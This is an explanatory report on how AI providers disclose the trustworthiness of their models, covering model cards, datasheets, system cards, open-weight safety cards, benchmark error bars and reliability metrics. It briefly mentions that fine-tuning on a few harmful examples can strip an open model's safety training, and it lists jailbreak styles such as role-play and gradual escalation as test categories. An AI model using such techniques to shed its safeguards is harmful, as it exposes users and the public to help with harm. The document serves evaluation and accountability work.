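# Transparency disclosures by AI model providers about the trustworthiness of their models

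## What is a transparency disclosure, and what is it meant to show?

A transparency disclosure is a document in which an AI model's provider reports how it built and tested the model, what the model can do, where it fails and who is responsible for it. The provider is the company or group that develops the model and makes it available to others. Most disclosures about a particular model are model cards or system cards, which the provider publishes at or near release. Providers began publishing disclosures voluntarily, and laws in California and the European Union now require parts of them. Disclosures are meant to let people who weren't involved in building a model judge whether to rely on it and for which purposes.

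### The information gap

A provider knows what data went into its model, which tests the model failed and which safeguards are running, but few others do. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that users, insurers, investors and policymakers are among those who are affected by the most capable AI systems but have little means of scrutinising them. They add that published material rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or lets a reader tell whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Outsiders know even less about models that a company uses only internally, for instance to do AI research, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes a separate set of disclosures for these models.

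Economists use the term "market for lemons" for a market in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to AI, where users often cannot verify a product's quality even after using it, since a system can look highly accurate while making serious mistakes. This also hurts careful providers. According to *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), companies that spend heavily on safety and oversight cannot reliably set their products apart from those of companies that merely claim to be responsible.

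Older industries show what can happen when a seller privately knows a product's risks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes how tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while the companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company told the public that such projections were speculative. The California report expressly does not accuse AI companies of the same motives. Its cases concern incentives, and they show that the public needed both the companies' information and someone independent to test what the companies said.

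A disclosure can mislead even when the provider is honest. The provider may not know where customers will use its system, so it may make inaccurate claims or leave out a limitation that matters there. *Information Flow*, a chapter of the March 2024 report on AI accountability by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), gives the example of an employer that uses an AI system in hiring and needs to know whether the people in the training data resemble its own applicants.

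### Four properties in one everyday case

Suppose a phone company puts a provider's model behind the chat window on its website, and customers use it to cancel their plans.

*Efficacy* is how well the model does the task it is offered for. Here, that is the share of requests that end with the right plan cancelled. A claim about efficacy has to name the task, because the phone company can learn almost nothing about cancellations from a high score in mathematics.

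*Reliability* is how consistently a model performs across repeated tries, small changes of input and conditions of use. A customer who types "cancel my subscription" and one who types "end my plan" want the same thing, and an assistant that serves only one of them is unreliable. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, where they measure reliability separately from accuracy. For one of their twelve metrics, they run each task several times, take its success rate *p*, compute (2*p* − 1)² and average the result over all tasks. An assistant that always handles four kinds of request out of five and always fails on the fifth scores 1, while one that succeeds four times in five on every kind scores 0.36. Both are right 80% of the time, but only with the first can the phone company avoid the failures by routing the fifth kind of request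 to a human. Across 15 models, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, so a provider that reports only accuracy does not show how reliable its model is.

*Safety* concerns the harm a model does or helps people to do. An assistant does harm if it wipes a customer's account or reveals a stranger's address, whereas failing to cancel a plan is only a nuisance. Rabanser and colleagues score safety as one minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. They keep this score out of their overall reliability figure because an average could hide the catastrophes of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. They deliberately leave out attackers. Disclosures about frontier models, the most capable of their time, usually use "safety" more broadly to include deliberate misuse such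 as cyberattacks, so two providers can both report on "safety" after testing quite different things.

*Accountability* means that identifiable people or bodies answer for a model and its harms, and can be held to commitments that others can inspect. If the assistant cancels the wrong line and a customer loses a number, the phone company may blame the model, and the provider may blame the way the phone company set it up. Accountability determines who has to put it right. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), the opening chapter of NTIA's report, adds that those responsible must be able to assure others that their systems are trustworthy, and must "face consequences when they are not". Accountability is a property of organisations, so no test of a model can measure it.

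These four cover a good part, though not all, of the best-known American list. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, in the chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023):

- valid and reliable: the system does what its intended use requires, and goes on doing it
- safe: it does not put people or their surroundings in danger
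- secure and resilient: it resists attacks and recovers from mishaps
- accountable and transparent: somebody answers for it, and people who deal with it can get information about it
- explainable and interpretable: people can learn how it reached an output and what that output means
- privacy-enhanced: it helps to guard people's anonymity and their control over their own data
- fair: its makers look for harmful bias and discrimination and keep them in check

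Efficacy and reliability both fall under "valid and reliable", which NIST treats as the basis for all the other characteristics. NIST considers a system valid when objective evidence shows that it meets the requirements of a specific intended use. It defines safety more broadly than Rabanser and colleagues do, covering danger to life, health, property and the environment. It lists accountability with transparency because it holds that accountability depends on transparency. Explainability, privacy and fairness are not separate items among the four, but they also matter in the phone company's case. For example, an assistant that understands some customers' dialects poorly is unfair to those customers, even if its average score is high.

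The list is not fixed. According to a note now at the top of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), NIST is revising the framework, in part because the White House told it in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Researchers divide trustworthiness differently. TrustLLM, a framework for language models summarised in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), has eight dimensions and lists truthfulness and machine ethics separately.

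### Property, claim, evidence and check

The property is how the model actually behaves, or how the organisation behind it does. The claim is what the provider asserts about it. Evidence is whatever supports the claim, such as test results or records, and a check is what somebody other than the provider does to find out whether the evidence holds up. For the phone company's assistant, with invented figures, they might look like this:

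| Property | Provider's claim | Evidence | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Cancels the right plan in 96% of requests | Results of 500 test chats, with the scoring method | Run new chats drawn from real customers' requests |
| Reliability | Performs equally well when customers reword a request | Success rates for repeated and reworded requests | Repeat the runs with other wordings and a slow billing system |
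| Safety | Never closes an account without confirmation | Logs of every closure during testing | Try to provoke an unconfirmed closure |
| Accountability | A named team resolves complaints within ten days | The published commitment and complaint records | Compare the records with what customers report |

The claims in the table are specific enough to be wrong. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) calls such statements verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood of being true people can assess with evidence and argument. "Our assistant is dependable" is too vague to qualify. The degree of certainty that evidence can provide also varies. A single unconfirmed closure refutes the safety claim, but no number of clean test runs can fully prove it. The paper draws a comparison with air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer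 because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions around airline safety, and the manufacturer's publicity about safety contributes little to that trust.

A disclosure can contain accurate evidence that doesn't measure the property in question. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks, the standard tests for language models. More than half had a contested definition of what they were supposed to measure, or no definition, and slightly under half offered no argument or data to show that they measured it. A provider can honestly report a "reasoning" score from such a test, and the reader still won't know how well the model reasons.

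Claims also go beyond their evidence. According to Oh (2026), in *Position*, people take "state of the art" to mean a sizeable lead that holds across most tasks and does not depend on one dataset. On ten public leaderboards, at least one of these assumptions failed in more than half of the comparisons between top models, even though one model had a higher average score.

*Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of research on the subject, found that nearly half of the papers it reviewed did not address verification or validation. It also argues that nobody can simply expect providers to give entirely accurate signals about their own products' limits, which seems right given the incentives in a market for lemons.

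Some writers make proof part of the definition of trustworthiness. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* reserves the word "trustworthy" for systems that can be shown, with evidence the public can inspect, to meet agreed standards. NTIA likewise makes trustworthiness depend partly on how well the people affected can interrogate a system. This is practical, since buyers can act only on what they can find out. But it treats having a property and proving it as the same thing, which obscures two common cases: the good model with a thin disclosure, and the poor model whose provider describes its failings fully and frankly. NIST separates the two ideas, saying that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, though it is hard to tell whether an opaque one is.

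### Push and pull

Outsiders can get information from a provider in two ways, which NTIA calls push and pull. Push means the provider publishes the information, and pull means outsiders get access to the system and examine it themselves.

NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024) describes the information that providers push out as covering both the system, including its training data, and its use, including reports of incidents. Some of this information goes to the public and some only to governments or other trusted groups. It goes out of date quickly because providers keep changing their systems, so NTIA wants them to keep updating their reports and model cards. For example, a failure rate from March may be wrong for the model that customers use in June.

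How much access an outsider needs depends on the question they want to answer. According to NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a researcher who suspects unlawful discrimination may need only a system's inputs and outputs, while an evaluator who wants to know what a thief could do with a stolen model may need its architecture and trained parameters. The risks of access include lawsuits against researchers, leaks of trade secrets and exposure of personal data, and NTIA concludes that someone must vet researchers and limit their access.

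Push mostly delivers claims, along with the evidence the provider chooses to show. Checking those claims usually requires some pull. The phone company can do a little of this alone by running last month's chats through the model before signing a contract, but it cannot see how the provider trained the model or which results it left unpublished. Publishing more would not fully solve this because, as Brundage and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper, many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want independent auditors with deep access to non-public information. Under NTIA's *Glossary of Terms* (2024), an audit can either verify the provider's claims or measure the system against criteria for trustworthy AI, regardless of any claims. If an audit only verifies claims, a provider cannot fail on a subject it never mentioned.

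### Who reads a disclosure

The phone company's customer wants to know whether the plan is really cancelled, while the phone company wants failure rates for its own kind of request. A regulator wants to know about harm and who is responsible, and an investor wants to know the possible costs. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue that companies should start from these differences, because readers use reports to make decisions and different decisions need different facts. No single report will serve everyone, since some readers care about the model, some about the whole system around it and some about the corporation.

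They rely mainly on materiality, a concept from financial reporting. Information is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of a report's main users. They say that, by this standard, benchmark results may help researchers and customers but are unlikely to mean much to investors or policymakers, who would benefit more from knowing where the risks concentrate and who on the board is responsible for them. Both writers come from sustainability reporting, and much of their work concerns investors. Their claim seems overstated for policymakers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls transparency about pre-release testing vital because such tests give early signs of how a model may affect society. It also favours disclosure to the public because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm.

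Allison-Hope and Wallace also ask for comparability, meaning standard topics and formats that let readers compare companies with each other and over time. Meta's early disclosures show why this is needed. Its 2023 card for the first LLaMA model broke down the training data by source, with 67% from one web collection, but a few months later the company described LLaMA 2's training data only as a new mix of publicly available data. NTIA notes that when documents are this uneven, readers cannot tell whether a company is hiding information or does not have it.

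A longer disclosure is not always more useful. In an experiment by Erlei and colleagues, participants could delegate decisions to AI systems, some of which were poor. Accuracy scores alone helped participants avoid the poor systems, and the benefit was enough to offset a doubling in the number of those systems. Participants who also saw a second indicator of quality avoided the poor systems too, but they delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. The experimenters set the scores, whereas a real provider would choose its own, so the result concerns how people use honest information. Disclosures can also cover the wrong information. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds a "specification gap" in many proposals for disclosing training data, meaning that the information they call for is not what their stated goals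 require.

### Labels are a different matter

"Transparency" also covers notices that tell people they are talking to an AI or that an image was made by a machine. Article 50 of the EU AI Act deals with these notices, which don't show how well the model works or how safe it is. The phone company's chat window could be correctly labeled as AI even if the assistant cancels the wrong plans. NTIA separates disclosures about outputs, including their use and provenance, from disclosures about systems. It groups incident reports with outputs, but a report that records harm a model has done is also relevant to the model's trustworthiness.

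## Which templates structure these disclosures?

Most disclosures about AI models take their headings from a few published templates. The oldest date from 2018, when a typical model did one narrow task, such as detecting smiles in photographs. Newer ones cover models that do many tasks, the products that use them, and the companies that run them. Providers don't have to use any of the templates below, but laws now require some of the same information, and the EU has its own Model Documentation Form.

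### Three templates from 2018

The earliest of the three templates covers only data, because a model tends to reproduce the faults of the data it learned from. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrows the idea from electronics, where even the simplest component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The datasheet's seven groups of questions cover motivation (why the creators made the dataset and who paid); composition (what it contains and what is missing); collection (how they gathered the data and whether the people in it consented); any cleaning and labelling; suitable and unsuitable uses; the terms of distribution; and maintenance, including who will correct mistakes.

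Gebru and colleagues tested the questions with product teams at two large American technology companies and revised the form as a result. Teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when these were grouped in their own section, so the final version spreads them through the other sections. After advice from outside lawyers, the researchers also replaced direct questions about legal compliance with factual ones that a team can answer without making a legal judgement.

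A datasheet does not describe how a model performs, and Gebru and colleagues state that it does not verify what is in a dataset. It also takes time to write and can expose a company to legal risk. According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), datasheets already cover some security information and need only a few more questions to cover the rest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (October 2026) still recommends that no training dataset enter a registry without a datasheet.

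Customers usually buy an online service, which may combine several models, rather than a dataset or a single model. Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM pointed out in *FactSheets* (2018) that safe components can add up to an unsafe system. They modelled their template on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a manufacturer's written statement that its product meets a standard, often based on its own tests. Certification is stricter because an outside body does the testing. The IBM team hoped that such sheets would keep AI services from becoming a market for lemons, in which buyers can't tell good products from bad and the bad ones drive out the good.

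A FactSheet has five parts: the service's purpose, basic performance, safety, security and lineage. The safety part covers bias, explainability and how the service handles unfamiliar data, and the security part covers attacks. Lineage records the training data and model versions that an auditor would need if the service harmed someone. The supplier can add test results later but cannot remove any, and each change to the service calls for a new version of the sheet. The supplier must also answer two questions about accountability that the other templates of 2018 barely address: whether people harmed by the service have any redress, and whether anyone other than the supplier has tested it.

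Arnold and colleagues filled in a disclosure template for an imaginary fingerprint-checking service. The supplier reports an equal error rate of 3.7%, meaning that wrong acceptances and wrong rejections each happen 3.7% of the time at the setting where they are equally common. It admits that the service works worse for children and people with a history of manual labour, has not been tested by a third party and offers no redress. But the supplier answers "Proprietary" when asked how it monitors for a decline in performance over time. The template allows this answer, so a supplier can complete every field and still withhold information a customer needs.

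Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, were concerned that companies released models whose errors came to light only when users ran into them. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her own face, and she and other researchers went on to show that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. A model card, as Mitchell and colleagues designed it, is a record of one or two pages with nine sections:

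- model details: the developer, date, version, type of model, licence and an address for questions
- intended use: the uses and users that the developer had in mind, and uses that are out of scope
- factors: the groups of people, equipment and surroundings that may affect performance
- metrics: the measures of performance, the reasons for choosing them and any cut-off values
- evaluation data: the test datasets, why the developer chose them and how it prepared them
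- training data: the same detail where possible, and otherwise a minimum
- quantitative analyses: results for each factor alone and for combinations of factors
- ethical considerations: sensitive data, possible harms and what the developer did about them
- caveats and recommendations: anything else, such as groups missing from the tests

Separate results for each group can hide problems that affect combinations of groups. Mitchell and colleagues recall a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors, which hired white women as secretaries and Black men for factory work. The judges reasoned that because the company hired many women and many Black people, it could not be discriminating against Black women. The sample card for a smile detector in Mitchell and colleagues' paper shows two problems that a single accuracy figure would have hidden. An unusually large share of the older men the model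 labelled as smiling were not smiling, and it missed a larger share of real smiles among men as a whole than among women.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes a sample model card for a classifier of toxic comments. Version 1 of the classifier performed badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did much better. Because results can change this much between versions, each release needs its own card.

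The model card template suits a model with a known task and a known group of users. For a general-purpose chatbot, nobody can list every use or test how well the model works for every group in each use. The card has no section on what happens after release, and its information on accountability is mostly the developer's name and an address for questions. Mitchell and colleagues admitted that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. They doubted that standardisation would soon be strict enough to prevent misleading cards, and also recommended outside audits.

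Model cards and datasheets have spread widely. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports that each has been cited more than 2,000 times and that Hugging Face, a large website for sharing open models, has adopted model cards. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) relays a concern that model cards may serve practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects.

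### From model cards to system cards

A two-page card has little room to describe the filters, instructions and usage rules that surround a model in use. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a much longer system card. The card described harmful behaviour that outside experts and OpenAI staff had provoked during testing, compared an early version of the model with the released one, and explained the measures OpenAI had taken in between. It put into practice the argument behind FactSheets that people need to know about the whole system.

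It also left out basic facts that have a place in the older templates. It described what the model refused to do in some detail but disclosed almost nothing about what went into it. As Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues note in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024), OpenAI openly withheld GPT-4's training data and size, citing competition and safety.

Later system cards were longer and still emphasized safety. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was about 120 pages long. It covered refusals, attacks on the models when they work as agents (carrying out tasks with software tools), signs of deception, and tests for severe risks such as help with biological weapons. Google calls its own documents model cards, so a document's name doesn't reliably indicate what it covers.

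No founding paper defines what a system card must contain, so each provider chooses its own headings and can change them from one release to the next. Researchers have written templates for parts of the document, including STREAM for safety tests and Evaluation Cards for test results more generally.

### Templates for comparing companies

Bommasani and colleagues based their template on social media transparency reports. Google began publishing figures on government requests for content removal and user data in 2010, and 88 technology companies had published similar reports by 2021. The reports usefully put the information in one place, under predictable headings and with some context. But each company chose what to count and how, so readers could rarely compare the reports. The EU's Digital Services Act then specified which figures large platforms must report. X's first report under the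 Act showed that it had more than 2,000 moderators whose main language was English, but at most two each for Dutch, Italian and Polish.

A Foundation Model Transparency Report would likewise have contents that the provider does not choose. ("Foundation model" is an academic term for a large model that others can adapt to many tasks.) It has 100 indicators, which come from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard that some of the same researchers had published in 2023. They fall into three domains:

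- upstream: the data, human labour and computing power that went into the model
- model: its capabilities, limitations and risks, and the tests of each
- downstream: how the provider distributes it, enforces its usage rules and tracks its effects

The questions are narrower than those in a model card, and providers must explain their methods. Bommasani and colleagues show why methods matter, using Google's published comparison of its Gemini model with GPT-4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Google used a more elaborate prompt for Gemini, with step-by-step reasoning, so part of Gemini's lead may have come from the prompting. A provider that won't answer a question should keep the field in the report and, where possible, give its reason, so that readers can at least see what is missing.

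They then compared the indicators with six government policies as they stood in February 2024: the EU AI Act, a US executive order, a bill before Congress, and voluntary codes from the White House, Canada and the G7 group of large economies. Fifty-seven of the 100 indicators were not in any of the six policies. The EU AI Act covered the most indicators, 30, and the executive order the fewest, 5. Three policies required nothing about upstream resources, and none required anything about the workers who label data.

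The figure of 57 measures how far the policies overlap with one research group's list, so it is weak evidence of their quality. Some policies required things that the list lacked, such as incident reports. The figure is also out of date, because President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025 and California has since made transparency reports legally required for frontier models. The attempt to fill in a sample report may be more informative. No single company disclosed enough to complete one, so Bommasani and colleagues combined the best answers from nine developers, and 18 indicators were still blank.

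A fixed list of fields has drawbacks too. Also in 2024, Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues set out principles instead of fields in *The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency*. The group included Margaret Mitchell and people who had worked on datasheets and FactSheets. They argue that documentation should be comparable (it follows a consistent format), legible (its intended readers can understand it), actionable (those readers can use it to make decisions) and robust (somebody keeps it up to date).

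Much of their paper is about how these principles conflict. A model that looks for cancer in X-rays needs a measure of how many real cases it catches, because missing a tumour is so dangerous. For a spam filter, plain accuracy may be enough, since losing a genuine email can be as bad as letting spam through. Using the same fields for both models would make their documents easier to compare but less useful. More detail can also reveal trade secrets or overwhelm a lay reader, and keeping a document current takes staff away from other work. Chmielinski and colleagues want documentation to be mandatory but don't believe one template can fit every case. This is sensible advice for someone designing a form, but it gives outsiders little to enforce, because a provider can say it follows CLeAR without disclosing any particular fact.

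The Hiroshima AI Process deals with companies more than with individual models. The G7 began it in 2023 and produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. According to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024), G7 members then asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, to find a way to monitor who applied the code. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page describes the resulting questionnaire, which opened in February 2025. Its questions follow the code's 11 actions and cover topics such as risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing.

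Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that pledged to take part in the first round of reporting, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. The OECD counts 25 reports from that round, but Perset and Fialho Esposito, who analysed the submissions for the OECD, refer to 20 organisations.

The framework is in use in late 2026. The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 on 28 May, with a simpler process for small and medium-sized firms. It is now open to companies that deploy other people's models as well as to large developers. At the launch, the OECD counted more than 50 companies that had pledged to complete it. Organisations can submit reports at any time, and the OECD publishes them on its website. The OECD has begun to analyse the new submissions, and *Governing agentic AI* covers what they contain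 about AI agents.

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires participating organisations to report at least once a year and attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge. CADE notes that the OECD does not treat participation as endorsement or certification. The reports can show whether a provider has a process for handling incidents, but the phone company from the previous section can't use them to find out how often a given model cancels the wrong plan.

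Formal standards bodies also work on documentation. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. An auditor can certify a company against it, but the certificate contains no test results for any model. ISO/IEC 12792, from 2025, classifies the kinds of information that make an AI system transparent to different groups. In the same year, NIST started a pilot project to write "zero drafts", early texts for standards bodies to develop, with dataset and model documentation as one of its subjects. ISO standards are voluntary and a zero draft is only a starting point, so there is still no common form that all providers must publish.

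### Why open-weight models need something more

Suppose the phone company downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can run and modify, and fine-tunes it by training it further on its own old support chats. The provider's card still describes the original model. If the card reports that the model refuses 95% of harmful requests, the provider measured that rate on the original model, before the phone company fine-tuned it.

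Fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training, and the person doing it may not notice. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that training on as few as ten harmful examples broke down many of the safeguards in Meta's open-weight Llama 2, and that even harmless training data weakened them. A provider that serves its model over the internet can watch for such changes and withdraw the model, but it can't do either once people have downloaded the parameters.

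Existing templates don't deal well with safety claims that no longer apply. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) grades how open a model is. Its model card should cover intended uses, evaluation, risks and mitigations, and must have an open licence. Other developers can therefore reuse the text, but they can also repeat an old safety claim for a model to which it no longer applies.

A similar problem affects the many open-weight models that learn partly from other models' outputs, through training examples or feedback those models generate. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this a hidden heritage problem, because a downstream developer cannot tell where a model's refusal habits came from. They found that nearly all of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face had a card, but only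 about three-quarters had safety-specific fields.

Their answer is a Safety Card, a template for open-weight models in public repositories. After the model's identity and intended uses, the provider fills in these main parts:

- heritage: the base model, and any other model that supplied training examples or feedback, including closed ones whose parameters the provider never had
- alignment provenance: each stage of training that shaped the model's behaviour, and whether humans or an AI gave the feedback
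- observed safety behaviour: how the model responded to direct harmful requests, reworded requests, role-play and gradual escalation, with the size of the test and who or what judged the answers
- known limitations: specific failures, and what the provider did not test

The next part is a notice for derivative models, which states that the safety properties on the card apply only to this release and do not automatically transfer. Anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes the model must update or replace the card, and distilling or merging the model calls for a new safety evaluation. The notice recommends that downstream developers at least spot-check the main safety scenarios after any fine-tuning, however minor it seems, and mark which parts of the old card are still valid. They should keep the heritage section and add their own changes to it. The accompanying guidelines let them refer to the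 original card but not copy it word for word.

For the phone company, this would mean testing its fine-tuned assistant again before putting it in the chat window, and publishing the results if it gave the model to others. That seems right, and much less trouble than dealing with an assistant that starts giving out customers' addresses.

The rest of the design is more debatable. Chae and colleagues make safety benchmark scores optional because they rank provenance above benchmarks. Yet a complete record of a fine-tuned model's lineage would not show how often it complies with harmful requests. Many of the fields on observed behaviour are tick-boxes, such as one for resisting role-play attacks, and give readers little information without a number. Chae and colleagues also claim that their card would improve matters, but they do not test this.

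The card itself does not compel downstream developers to obey the notice. Chae and colleagues acknowledge this and propose tying the card to an acceptable use policy and a licence that includes the policy. Standard open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 grant broad rights that can conflict with use restrictions. Chae and colleagues also want websites such as Hugging Face to remove models with a record of misuse. They answer the objection that providers will describe their own models too favourably by arguing that the card, policy and licence have to agree, which makes them harder to slant than a single document. This is only partly convincing, since the same provider writes or chooses all three.

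### Which properties each template covers

The table shows where each template can cover the four properties. It omits CLeAR, which has no fields, and its entries for system cards describe common practice.

| Template | Efficacy | Reliability | Safety | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet (2018) | None; covers data only | Errors and gaps in the data | Sensitive content, tasks to avoid | Creators, funders, consent, maintenance |
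| FactSheet (2018) | Test methods and results | Unfamiliar data, changes over time | Bias, known risks, attacks | Redress, outside tests, version records |
| Model card (2018) | Results by group and intended use | Variation across conditions, margins of error | Possible harms and mitigations | Developer's name and contact address |
| System card (2023) | Usually some benchmark scores | Varies by provider | Main subject | Varies by provider |
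| Foundation Model Transparency Report (2024) | Tests of capabilities and limitations | Tests of trustworthiness | Risks, mitigations and tests of both | Usage rules, enforcement, appeals |
| Hiroshima report (2025) | Company practices, no set model scores | Company practices, no set model scores | Risk assessment and management | Incident reporting, yearly attestation |
| Safety Card (2026) | Outside its scope | Optional tests of truthfulness and robustness | Main subject | Heritage, safety contact, links to licence and use policy |

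## What should a provider report about how well and how reliably a model works?

The figure that readers usually meet first in a disclosure is a score on a test. Suppose a provider reports that its model cancelled the right plan in 95% of test chats. The phone company can do little with that number until it also knows:

- the exact model: its version and date, and how much reasoning it did before answering, which customers can often adjust
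- the test set: its name and version, which part of it the provider used and how many questions that part contains
- the prompt and tools: the instructions the model received, and whether it could search, run code or keep notes
- the number of tries: whether the model had one attempt at each question or several, and how the provider combined them
- the scoring rule: what counts as correct, who or what did the marking, and how a refusal counts
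- the margin of error: how far the score might move with a different sample of questions
- possible leakage: whether the model could have met the questions during training
- the tester: the provider itself, a contractor it paid, or somebody independent

A model's name alone may not identify the version. *The Murky State of Frontier AI Transparency*, by the US advocacy group ARI, gives the example of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic updated in 2024 under the same name. The company published much better benchmark results but did not explain what it had changed. Many developers began calling the new version Claude 3.6 to avoid confusion.

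### The margin of error

A test contains only some of the questions it could have contained. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as a random draw from a much larger pool and works out how far the score would typically move with another draw. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. For 95% on 500 chats, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05/500), or 0.0097. The interval is therefore about 1.9 percentage points either way, from 93.1% to 96.9%. With only 50 chats it would be 6 points either way. To halve the margin, a provider needs four times as many questions.

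The formula works badly for scores close to 100%. If the assistant gets all 500 chats right, the calculated error is zero, but an assistant that fails 0.6% of the time would also get all 500 right in about one of every twenty tests.

It also assumes that the questions are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose the 500 chats are 100 requests in five wordings each. If the model always treats the five wordings alike, the provider has only 100 separate pieces of evidence, and the margin is 4.3 points instead of 1.9. Miller recommends "clustered" standard errors, which account for the correlation between scores within a group. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. For an Anthropic model, the clustered standard error on DROP was 1.34 points, three times the 0.44 calculated by treating every question as independent. A provider should therefore state the number of groups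 as well as the number of questions.

Asking a model each question several times and averaging the results also makes its score more precise, but it can't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. In one of Miller's worked cases, asking each question four times halves the variance (the square of the standard error), and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

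Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature to make its answers vary less, because this can change the score itself. At a temperature of zero, the model gives its most likely answer every time. Miller constructs a true-or-false test on which a model averages 67% at its normal temperature and 75% at zero. If customers use the normal temperature, the 75% overstates the accuracy they will get.

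A provider that compares models should report a margin of error for the difference between their scores. Miller illustrates this with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH, which has 5,000 problems, and trails by 3.1 points on HumanEval, which has 164. Only the MATH gap is statistically significant, even though it is smaller. On HumanEval, the confidence interval for the gap runs from 7.2 points behind to 1.0 ahead, so Galleon may not be worse. These intervals come from comparing the models question by question, which removes some of the noise because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. Outsiders can do this only if the provider publishes its results for each question, or at least the correlation between the two models' scores.

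Few disclosures go this far. In 2024, Miller found that results from question-and-answer tests largely lacked error bars and named Meta's Llama 3 report as an exception, though its intervals for reading tests were probably too narrow. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for calculating these intervals, finds that researchers still largely publish scores without them. Published margins can also be wrong. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines understate standard errors by 40% to 60%. If that applied to the phone company's case, a stated margin of 1.9 points should be about 3 to 5 points.

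### Right on average and right every time

Asking each question several times can show a difference in reliability between two models that both score 95%. If one model has a 95% chance of success on every try, independent of its other tries, it will get five out of five tries right on about 77% of questions (0.95⁵). If the other always answers the same 95% of questions correctly and always fails the rest, it will get all five tries right on 95% of all questions.

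If failures are independent, a customer whose cancellation goes wrong can ask again, and only one in 400 customers will have both attempts fail. This helps only if the customer notices the first failure. If the same requests fail every time, asking again is useless, so the phone company would need to route those requests to a person.

Researchers write pass@*k* for the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds, and pass^*k* for the chance that all *k* do. If a model succeeds on *c* of *n* recorded tries, the estimates are

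pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For a question that a model gets right on five tries out of six, pass@1 is 83%, pass@4 is 100% and pass^4 is 33%. A provider could publish any of these honestly, which is why a score without the number of tries is so hard to interpret.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers grouped 544 questions into 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variants with small changes, for example to names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. At least three out of four people had to solve the original without tools, which usually took them a minute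 or two. Then 18 models answered every question six times, also without tools.

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get a whole family of four questions right, with no mistakes in four tries at each question. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure. Weaker models' scores dropped much further. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite fell from 69% to 19%, and Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind on whole families.

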